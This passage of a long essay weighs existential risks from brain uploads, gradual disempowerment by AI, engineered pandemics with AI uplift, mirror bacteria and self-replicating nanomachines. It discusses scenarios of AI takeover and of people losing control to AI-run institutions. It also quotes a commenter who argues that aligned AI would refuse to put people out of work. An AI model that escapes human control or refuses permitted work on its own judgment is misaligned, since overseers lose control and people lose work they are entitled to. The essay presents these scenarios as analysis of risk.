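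A commenter on Hanson's reply thought that even small improvements would spread very quickly. Someone who could run the same worker on 10% less computing power could take over an industry with copies. The improved lawyer in the earlier example costs $675 to run, so she could pay her designers 5% of a $750 wage, about $38, and still undercut everyone else.

Hanson's reply is most convincing for the early years, when people could copy brains but not edit them much. He offered no assurances about the long term. In his 1994 article, the upload era ends once people can substantially modify minds or build human-level AI cheaply, and he says little about what comes next.

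### What competition might remove

Bostrom was more worried about what comes next. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that competition could go on producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, uploads work all the time because those who stop to enjoy themselves fall behind. In another, they hire specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking, such as calculating or negotiating contracts, because the programs do it better. Eventually nobody is left who experiences anything, although the economy is still growing.

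In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala (2012) counted our inability to outsource our minds like this, or to build superintelligent AI, among the limits that still protect us. He compared the danger to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a virus's genetic material everything it needed to copy itself. Over many rounds of copying, it lost most of its length because shorter strands copied faster. Sotala feared that, in much the same way, AIs unburdened by respect for human life and property could outcompete AIs that had it.

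Bostrom considered whether the things we value would survive because they are useful, as Hanson later argued. Art, humour and play may have evolved partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. But future minds might have more efficient ways of proving their abilities, such as letting a trusted inspector examine them. The two therefore disagree partly over the empirical question of how much of human nature would still be worth the resources it uses once someone can redesign it.

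Even a small handicap compounds over time. Suppose two families of uploads start out equally rich, but one reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on enjoyment and grows by 9%. After 500 years, the second family owns about 1% of their combined wealth, though nobody has attacked it and it is vastly richer than when it started. If energy and land are plentiful, it may have lost nothing that matters. But if the two families are bidding for the same limited supply, the second could lose nearly all of its share.

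Shulman gave a reason to be less worried in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. People who want a happy universe can put off most of their spending on happiness until they have settled it, so they can expand almost as fast as people who only want to expand. On this argument, competition favours patience and an interest in acquiring resources, both of which are compatible with many values. The argument holds only if the competition eventually ends, because settlers who always have to defend what they have against neighbours who spend nothing on happiness would have to keep putting off their own spending on it.

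Bostrom thought that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a singleton that changed what evolution rewards, for example by taxing the ways of life that would otherwise win and supporting those we value. Even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced might be enough. The remedy would need to be in place before the wrong kind of minds became too powerful. But a singleton might itself get stuck in a poor form, which was the last scenario on Dai's list. People will therefore want a singleton only if they fear competition more than stagnation.

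### Whether uploads count as AI risk

Shulman counted brain emulations as AI, which put three of the five scenarios in *against “AI risk”* under the label “AI risk” that Dai disliked. Those three were uploads living in poverty, a stagnant upload singleton, and drifting values among our successors. Shulman said that people writing for a broad audience usually describe emulation as a kind of AI, though specialists sometimes contrast the two.

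Dai replied that two recent LessWrong posts had used "AI risk" to mean an AI, not an upload, that rapidly destroys civilisation, and that Muehlhauser's introductory website, Facing the Singularity, discussed that danger and none of the others. He asked whether this was enough to show that many people understood the phrase narrowly, and whether a newcomer would conclude that the group cared about a fairly narrow range of scenarios, and was told "Yes."

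They had more trouble finding a better name. Dai suggested "Singularity-related risks and opportunities", but Shulman thought "Singularity" brought foom to mind even more than "AI" did. Another commenter offered "future-tech threats and opportunities".

Whether "AI risk" includes uploads matters because uploads and other AI call for different work. An upload already has a person's values, so the usual alignment problem of getting human values into a machine doesn't arise. People would instead have to decide who may make copies, who owns them and how they vote, since "one man, one vote" makes little sense if one man can make a million copies of himself. If "AI risk" includes uploads but nearly everyone working on it studies alignment, donors may wrongly believe that someone is working on the upload problem. Including uploads also raises estimates of the risk from AI.

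The danger from competing uploads also affects the argument for leverage, because one competent team couldn't prevent a race to the bottom among them. One commenter pointed out that preventing such a race would take cooperation from most people, as preventing war does. Dai argued that an opportunity unrelated to AI might reduce the danger from AI, so it made little sense to plan for AI alone.

Shulman gave a separate answer about bad philosophies spreading among ordinary humans. He argued that people already spend enormous sums fighting over politics, norms and values, so a few more people joining in would make little difference. He thought it more promising to influence when and how the most important new technologies arrive. His argument is about how neglected and tractable the problem is, so it doesn't show that value drift would do less harm than AI.

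### Whether uploads could still come first

Everything Hanson wrote about uploads depends on their arriving before human-level AI, and brain emulation is still a long way off. One requirement is a connectome, a map of the brain's cells and the connections between them. In 1986 biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), by Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, maps a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), by the MICrONS Consortium, covers about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, but only in a cubic millimetre of tissue, a tiny part of the mouse's brain.

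A map also doesn't show how each cell behaves. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), used the fly map to simulate the brain, treating every neuron as the same simple electrical device. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, which is impressive for a fly. But it left out most of the brain's chemistry and didn't learn anything, whereas Hanson's lawyer would have to remember her training and pick up new skills.

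A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly. Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain range from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if mapping the mouse brain cost $1 billion and the price per neuron stayed the same, mapping one human brain would cost more than $1 trillion. Better automation could greatly reduce the price, as it has for reading DNA, but the map would be only the first step toward an upload.

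Meanwhile, AI has advanced without anyone understanding the brain. Hanson allowed in a footnote that computers in 1994 might already be powerful enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". AI programs now draft contracts, while no mammal has been uploaded. Uploads are therefore very unlikely to come first unless governments stop AI development for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt. It would make the upload scenario relevant again, and its designers would have to decide whether it also covered brain emulation.

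### Losing the future without uploads

The argument about wages applies to any worker that people can copy. If $750 a year of computing could run an AI program that does everything a lawyer does, the job would pay about $750 a year. Hanson could at least say that his uploads valued their lives, but an AI might have no experiences, or experiences that nobody knows how to judge.

Dai had already made the worry more general in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, posted soon after his question in April 2012. He wrote that "slow steady progress towards losing the future is just as worrisome" as a sudden disaster. So he thought debates about whether AI could take off quickly, or would certainly destroy civilisation, were largely beside the point. Anyone who thought the problem unimportant would have to argue that even a modest superintelligence was impossible, that the future would be close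 to the best possible if everyone simply pursued their own research, or that we don't really care about the distant future.

A commenter called this a false dilemma, because humans might improve their own intelligence long before anyone built a superintelligent AI. Another replied that people who slowly become something else can lose their values on the way, so improving human intelligence doesn't avoid the problem. Another objection was that Dai's argument only works for people who won't settle for "good enough" when something better is possible. This seems right, since someone content with a decent future has much less reason to worry than someone who compares it with the best one. Dai suggested that people who didn't see why things would go badly by default should perhaps hear about the Malthusian scenario first.

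He was less sure what to do about it. He wanted to persuade promising researchers to choose other careers, but admitted that the argument could apply just as easily to computer hardware, and that there was no natural place to draw the line. He hoped to slow AI progress but did not expect to stop it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose influence even if no AI tried to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fight, and governments that depend on taxes from wages have to keep wage-earners reasonably satisfied. As AI takes over this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. Losses of influence in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers might use their profits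 to lobby for laws that protect AI-run businesses, and voters might rely on AI for information about those laws.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a later post by Dai, made much the same argument about alignment research. The commenter thought a properly aligned AI would refuse to put large numbers of people out of work or fill the internet with junk, so companies have to build AI that is misaligned in at least these ways. However much good research there is, the commenter argued, markets and governments will use the parts that make AI serve them, and they "don't necessarily need most people".

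The natural reply is that aligned AI could solve this problem too. People whose AI advisers really worked for them would know what was happening, and could use their votes and savings to stop it while they still had influence. Hanson's answer for uploads would also apply, since humans who owned shares might get richer even as their work became worthless. In 1994 he told readers who didn't want to be widely copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

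Good advice may not be enough, though. A company that keeps its human workers can lose customers to one that replaces them, and a country can fall behind its rivals in the same way, even if everyone understands the danger. Shareholders also depend on governments to protect their property, and they would have few ways to insist on that protection if governments no longer needed their work, taxes or military service. Aligned AI would make an agreement easier to design and monitor, but people would still have to reach one before they lost the power to do so.

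In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) include these problems in a longer list. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving little time to deal with new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, the legal status of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and decisions that permanently fix one set of values. They accept that some of these problems can wait for an aligned superintelligence, which would be better at solving them. But others involve decisions that people will make before it exists, such as who controls it, and these may be impossible to reverse. AI is still their main subject, but they see preventing an AI takeover as only part of the work.

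Dai took a related view of which problems need attention in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), which divides problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them. Leaders probably won't release an AI with an unsolved problem they understand, but they may well release one with a problem they don't. Suppose a company is delaying release until it fixes two well-understood problems, and outside researchers help it finish in three years instead of five. Researchers then have two fewer years to work on the obscure problems before the AI comes out. Dai concluded that work on well-understood problems could do harm, and that explaining an obscure problem to leaders was almost as good as solving it.

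He listed his own candidates in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. Power might corrupt the people whom AI makes very powerful, or reveal that their values were never very good. AI might manipulate people into changing their values, deliberately or by accident. AI systems that coordinate much better than humans might run far larger organisations, concentrating wealth and power. Because so many things could go wrong, Dai thought a short pause in AI development might achieve surprisingly little compared with a long one. If so, the earlier illustration, in which two years of delay reduce the risk by a percentage point, may overstate the benefit of short delays.

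The argument about well-understood problems depends on leaders stopping when they see a problem, and one commenter doubted that they do. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead anyway, solving the problems they understand makes the AI safer without bringing its release forward by much. The same commenter worried that Dai's advice would move talented people from urgent problems to fruitless ones.

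This commenter also asked why most of Dai's philosophical problems couldn't wait until after someone had built a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it. Dai replied by linking to an earlier discussion of what he calls "morality is scary", the idea that human morality often comes from status competitions that exaggerate arbitrary parts of our values. The commenter conceded that the public might use its control over a corrigible AI to replace right answers with wrong ones, and suggested shielding a group of philosophers from public pressure while they worked on the questions. Someone else replied that whoever controls the AI then needs aligning.

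Dai doubts that leaders will ever understand all the problems on his list. He thinks future AI advisers might, but only if they are good at philosophy, and making them so is another problem he thinks most people are neglecting.

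## The case for putting engineered pandemics first

Unlike the obscure problems on Dai's list, pandemics are easy for voters and ministers to understand without any philosophy, because they keep happening. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists some of the worst. The plague of Justinian killed about 25 million people in the sixth century, more than 10% of everyone alive. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many over the twentieth century.

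People who put engineered pandemics first can point to past plagues and add that someone might design the next one. AI has never caused a comparable disaster, so the case for putting it first depends on arguments about systems that nobody has built. At least one government had a biological weapons programme in most years of the last century, and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, also tried to acquire biological weapons. No such group has yet had the skill to cause a catastrophe, but biotechnology is getting easier to use and more people are learning it. An engineered pandemic could happen before anyone builds superintelligence, and people already know a good deal about how to defend against one.

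According to Shulman, Bill Gates held roughly this position in 2012, seeing AI as the larger existential risk but biology as the larger and more tractable catastrophic risk in the medium term. These beliefs are consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next twenty years bring a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people, and that one such pandemic in a thousand ends humanity. Suppose also that AI has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. Pandemics then account for 100 million expected deaths among people now alive, and AI for 40 million. But the existential risk from AI is 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% from pandemics. Someone would therefore start with biology if they counted only people now alive, but with AI if they counted future generations as Bostrom does.

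Shulman concluded from this that biological threats will attract more money than someone who cares mainly about extinction would choose to give them, because most people are about as willing to act against a catastrophe as against extinction. That person should therefore spend their own money elsewhere. This advice is sound only if biological threats pose little risk of extinction.

Gates may also have been wrong about catastrophes. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, in a 2022 tournament both experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or extinction.

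### Why some people would probably survive

When a pandemic begins, some people will be out of reach on remote islands, at polar stations or at sea, and others will have genes that protect them. Everyone else will stay at home, close borders and look for treatments once they notice the threat. Evolution may also help, because a disease that kills its hosts very efficiently often spreads less efficiently.

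These obstacles grow as the death toll rises, because the people still alive are increasingly the isolated, the resistant and the careful. The RAND team that studied extinction thought a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. To get from 8 billion people down to 8,000, a disease would have to cut the population tenfold six times. Killing 90% of people is one such cut, and killing 99% is two.

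Some communities have come much closer to dying out than humanity as a whole has. When European diseases reached the native peoples of north-eastern America, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki lost 98%. Disease has also driven other species extinct, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. That rat lived only on one island, though, while people live all over the world.

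Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept most of this. No existing disease combines all the traits that would make it most dangerous, and they think natural evolution is unlikely to produce one that does. They worry that people might make one deliberately. However, few people would want to kill everyone, and even Aum Shinrikyo may not have wanted to. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) says the cult expected its own members to survive as an elect.

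### Three estimates of the extinction risk

Since nobody has data on human extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three different ways.

The first method was to use an informal survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant thought there was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.

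The second estimate started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens, which put the annual chance that an accident in the United States starts a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that only a quarter of such research takes place in the US. This gave a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.

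The third method used the sizes of past attacks and wars. Small attacks are common and large ones are rare, and the numbers roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack less likely by the same factor. For biological and chemical terrorism, that factor is about three. If the pattern continues all the way up, the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is:

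(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000

If we assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that 5 billion deaths would lead to extinction, the risk of extinction from terrorism is about 1.4 in a million each year. A similar calculation for war gives about 0.5 in a million.

| Method | Extinction risk over a century |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic (to 2100) | 2% |
| Survey, natural pandemic (to 2100) | 0.05% |
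| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, war | 0.005% |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% |

The highest of these figures is 12,500 times the lowest, and all three methods have serious problems. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks probably worry about them more than most. The second method's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, which the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary", and changing it to 1 in 100 would make the answer a hundred times larger.

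The power law has to extend far beyond the recorded attacks. In one list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, the only deadly one was the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. An attack that killed 5 billion would be a billion times deadlier. In 2017, it would still have left over 2 billion survivors, so a 10% chance of extinction afterwards seems high.

The estimates could also be much too low, because they rely on the past and leave out the possibility that new technology will let far more people build advanced weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty about such a small estimate should not reassure us. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million, and a 10% chance that we have misunderstood the problem and it is really 1%, the overall risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason not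 to dismiss biological risk, but it can't put it ahead of AI risk, where the uncertainty is at least as great.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists gave a different reason to think that a biological disaster might leave no survivors. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against creating bacteria made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves. All known organisms make their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would do the opposite.

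Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists thought it could spread through the environment like an invasive species, and they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

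Most of what protects us from an ordinary plague would not protect us from a mirror bacterium. People can hide from a virus as long as nobody brings it to them, but a mirror bacterium might be in the soil and water around them, where they would be exposed to it every day. Lucky genes might not help if nobody's immune system could recognize the bacterium. Survivors might also run short of food because their crops and animals could be dying too.

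Adamala and colleagues stressed that their analysis was uncertain. Most of them had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, so their warning is more persuasive than one from people who already opposed the research. They estimated that making a mirror bacterium would not be possible for at least a decade. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that someone could do it within 10 to 30 years.

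Other scientists, including David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, are less worried. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), he points out that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several existing antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He considers drug-resistant versions of ordinary germs a much greater danger. If he is right about immunity, the worst scenarios become far less likely. Antibiotics alone would be less reassuring, because people could not treat a whole forest with them.

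Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, supported a cautious approach but didn't think anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*.

So far, scientists seem to have heeded the warning. BBC Science Focus reports that no research groups are known to be trying to create mirror organisms, although the EU, the US and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations for those guardrails. Its co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of an institute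 in the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines, and nearly everyone wants that research to continue. But some of it could also bring a complete mirror cell closer, and the remaining disagreement among scientists is mostly about how much of the cell's machinery anyone should be allowed to build.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that people might get no second attempt with mirror life, much as Yudkowsky and Soares argue about AI. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs, and they think containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Shulman had argued that people can learn from small biological disasters, but mirror life might not cause any small disasters to learn from.

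Mirror life may nevertheless be much easier to prevent than dangerous AI. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (May 2026) gives five conditions that made the pause work. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, there were few enough researchers to coordinate, no government had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Hardly any of these conditions hold for AI, which companies and governments are spending enormous sums to develop. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk as cheaply as possible could therefore make mirror life a top priority, even if they think AI is far more likely to kill everyone.

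### How AI changes the risk

An AI can make biology more dangerous without taking over the world, simply by helping a person who wants to cause harm. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a disease and help release it. AI companies can train their systems to refuse, but he doubts that such safeguards will last.

Some of the relevant tools are already public. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, screened more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. They classed 13 of these as a high priority for action, and many of the riskiest were fully open source.

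The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the most systematic attempt so far to quantify the danger. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in language models would change that chance.

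The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well on the test until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. According to the experts' answers, then, the higher figure already applied when the study came out.

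The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. With safeguards, their estimate fell to 0.4%, almost back to the baseline. The safeguards were that AI companies keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against misuse, and that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Another estimate, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only epidemics started by a lone attacker. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus that could cause an epidemic by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million for each extra epidemic.

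These numbers are alarming for public health but are weak evidence about extinction. A global catastrophe is usually defined as one that kills at least 800 million people, which is 8,000 times the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. AI may not raise the chance of an enormous epidemic as much as it raises the chance of a small one, because it helps beginners most, and a beginner who can copy a known disease is still a long way from designing a new one that could kill everybody.

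It is also unclear how much AI helps beginners in practice. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the full set, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The groups were about equal in size, so these figures represent four and five people. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a real benefit.

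The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how forecasters reacted to this trial, which the organisation Active Site ran. The superforecasters had predicted its results better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected other obstacles to matter too, including a lack of people who want to cause an outbreak.

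The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI companies have since described their newer ones as more dangerous. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology in its system card, the safety assessment a company publishes for a model. OpenAI uses this category for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the companies' own judgements, and a model can pass a difficult written test without making a novice competent in a laboratory.

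### Whether this supports AI first or biology first

If AI helps someone start a pandemic, those who put AI first and those who put pandemics first can both count the deaths as evidence for their own priority. Counting the deaths twice makes both problems look bigger but doesn't help anyone decide what to do, so it is more useful to ask what would have prevented the attack.

Alignment might not prevent an engineered pandemic. An AI that does what its user wants will help a user who wants to start a plague. An AI that follows its maker's intentions can refuse, but this protects people only if every capable AI has a maker who wants it to refuse and can keep the safeguards in place. Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He sees the fundamental problem as the power that superintelligence gives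 people, whether or not it escapes their control.

This is an argument for restricting powerful AI, so in one sense it supports putting AI first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario, AI accounts for 0.95 of the 1.25 percentage points of annual risk. But the safeguards that removed most of this risk covered both AI and biology. DNA screening, masks and clean air also work against an attacker who never uses AI. They might help against a hostile AI that used a pathogen, although RAND's extinction report assumed that such an AI would go on to hunt for survivors.

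AI-assisted biology therefore strengthens the case for controlling access to AI and for defending against disease. It offers much less support for the focus that Dai questioned in 2012, because an attacker doesn't need a fast takeoff or an AI with goals of its own. The danger could also arrive well before superintelligence, so even someone who thinks AI is the greater existential risk has a reason to work on biological defences now.

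### What the defences would cost

Vaccines are the best-known defence against a pandemic, but they take time to develop, and an attacker might choose a disease that existing vaccines don't protect against. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), a RAND report, considered what the United States could do until a vaccine was ready. It examined three kinds of pathogen: one that spreads very fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that saturates the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria would be an example of the last kind.

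Respirators and air cleaning are the most mature defences. Both are already on sale, and RAND recommended larger stockpiles of them against the first two kinds of pathogen. They should work against a new airborne disease, since filters trap particles regardless of which pathogen they carry. The first people to protect would be those who keep hospitals, transport, water and electricity running, because a failure in one of these services can make the others fail. If there are 50 million such workers and a reusable respirator costs $40 (invented but plausible figures), equipping them all would cost $2 billion, plus the cost of replacement filters, fitting and training.

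Early detection is less developed. Most tests are designed to detect a particular disease, so they can miss a new one that spreads unnoticed. RAND wanted a network that could detect any pathogen, without being designed for specific ones in advance. A warning before people fall ill would give everyone time to put on the respirators.

Screening DNA orders depends more on legislation than on new technology. Many suppliers already check what customers order and who they are, but the checks are voluntary and some suppliers skip them. The fall in the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% assumed that major economies had made screening compulsory. Campaigners against mirror life want similar rules, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (October 2026) proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

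Better health systems cost more, but they help with natural diseases too. The World Bank estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of keeping this up for a century at about $250 billion. They assumed that it would reduce existential risk by only 1%, since someone who wanted to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medicine. They then calculated:

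cost per year of life saved = cost ÷ (chance of extinction × years of life lost × share of risk removed)

They assumed extinction would eliminate about 10¹⁶ years of life, roughly 10 billion people on Earth for another 1.6 million years. With the survey's 2% risk, the cost is $250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per year of life. With their lowest risk estimate, it is about $1,600, still far below the $100,000 per year of life that rich countries often accept for medical treatment.

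But nearly all of those years belong to people who haven't been born. With the future discounted at 5% a year, the survey's estimates gave a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, and the laboratory estimates gave $330,000 to $16 million. If the lower laboratory estimates of risk are right, a government that cares mostly about living people would do better to spend the money on ordinary health care, at least if preventing extinction were the only benefit.

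Some measures against engineered pandemics are so cheap that the exact probability of one hardly matters. In 2017, the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Bioweapons control was very neglected, though Shulman was probably right that biology as a whole gets far more attention than AI safety did in 2012.

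None of these measures would do much against a pathogen that saturates the environment. Adamala and colleagues thought no countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems, and Kalra and colleagues put prevention first for the same reason. RAND recommended research into sealed safe zones where people could live for long periods, but nobody yet knows how to keep a large population alive in them. A few thousand survivors might be enough to prevent extinction, so someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future might fund safe zones before respirators, though almost everyone else would want the respirators first.

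## Why molecular nanotechnology lost its place near the top

The fear that mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water resembles a much older one, that machines the size of bacteria could do the same. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced many people to molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that build things by placing molecules exactly where a program specifies. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. If it could get its parts and energy from common materials, it would compete with living things for them. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People who followed the subject called this "grey goo".

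Drexler's other fear was that governments would use nanotechnology deliberately. A government with assemblers could make advanced weapons in vast numbers within days, and the first to do so might quickly gain a decisive military advantage. Destroying the Earth with bombs would take rare isotopes and a lot of exotic equipment, but destroying it with replicators could start with a single speck made of ordinary elements. Drexler also thought that a government with both assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers, and might kill them. *Gradual Disempowerment* made a related argument about AI almost forty years later.

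### How fast machines could copy themselves

Drexler's example is a replicator made of a billion atoms, which places a million atoms per second and so takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Working alone, it makes 36 copies in ten hours. But if every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds:

number after t seconds = 2^(t/1,000)

If a single replicator and its copies double in number every 1,000 seconds, there are 2³⁶ of them, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, if they didn't run out of materials long before then.

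Robert Freitas believed in molecular manufacturing and wanted to know whether anyone could stop a replicator that ate living things. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he worked out how much real-world conditions would slow it down. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23% of that is carbon, the main ingredient of the replicators he considered. If a replicator took 100 seconds to copy itself and nothing slowed it down, its descendants could use up all this carbon in about two hours.

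The replicators would first have to reach their food. Carried by wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones. An attacker could release them in many places, while a laboratory accident would probably happen in one. The replicators might also run short of some elements. The designs of the time used far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less. *grey goo is unlikely*, a later LessWrong post, also argues that scarce materials would limit replicators, as a lack of iron often limits algae and bacteria.

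Freitas thought waste heat was a more serious limit. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules, so converting the whole biosphere would release roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. Releasing that heat over 20 months would be like making the Sun about 5% brighter, and would warm the planet by about 4°C. Converting the biosphere in a couple of weeks would bring the average surface temperature close to the boiling point of water. Slower replicators would stay cooler and be harder to notice, but plants would have more time to grow back. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for people to respond.

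The heat limit depends on the replicators wasting energy. Drexler had suggested that machines might eventually use a thousandth as much energy. The last doubling could then take less than twenty minutes without boiling anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design for such a machine. In an email to a discussion list, *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) disputed Freitas's assumption that all the heat would slow the replicators down.

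Other readers doubted that noticing the problem would be enough. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed the programmer Hal Finney's objection that a worldwide defence would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, so grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built that defence. Finney also thought Freitas had given the defenders much better technology than the attackers, since the defenders could check every cell on the planet while the attackers used energy less efficiently than a green plant. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, still thought a defence was feasible, but accepted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that it would take significant effort. They opposed banning the research because they expected a ban to fail and to slow responsible groups the most.

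### Ahead of nuclear war and AI

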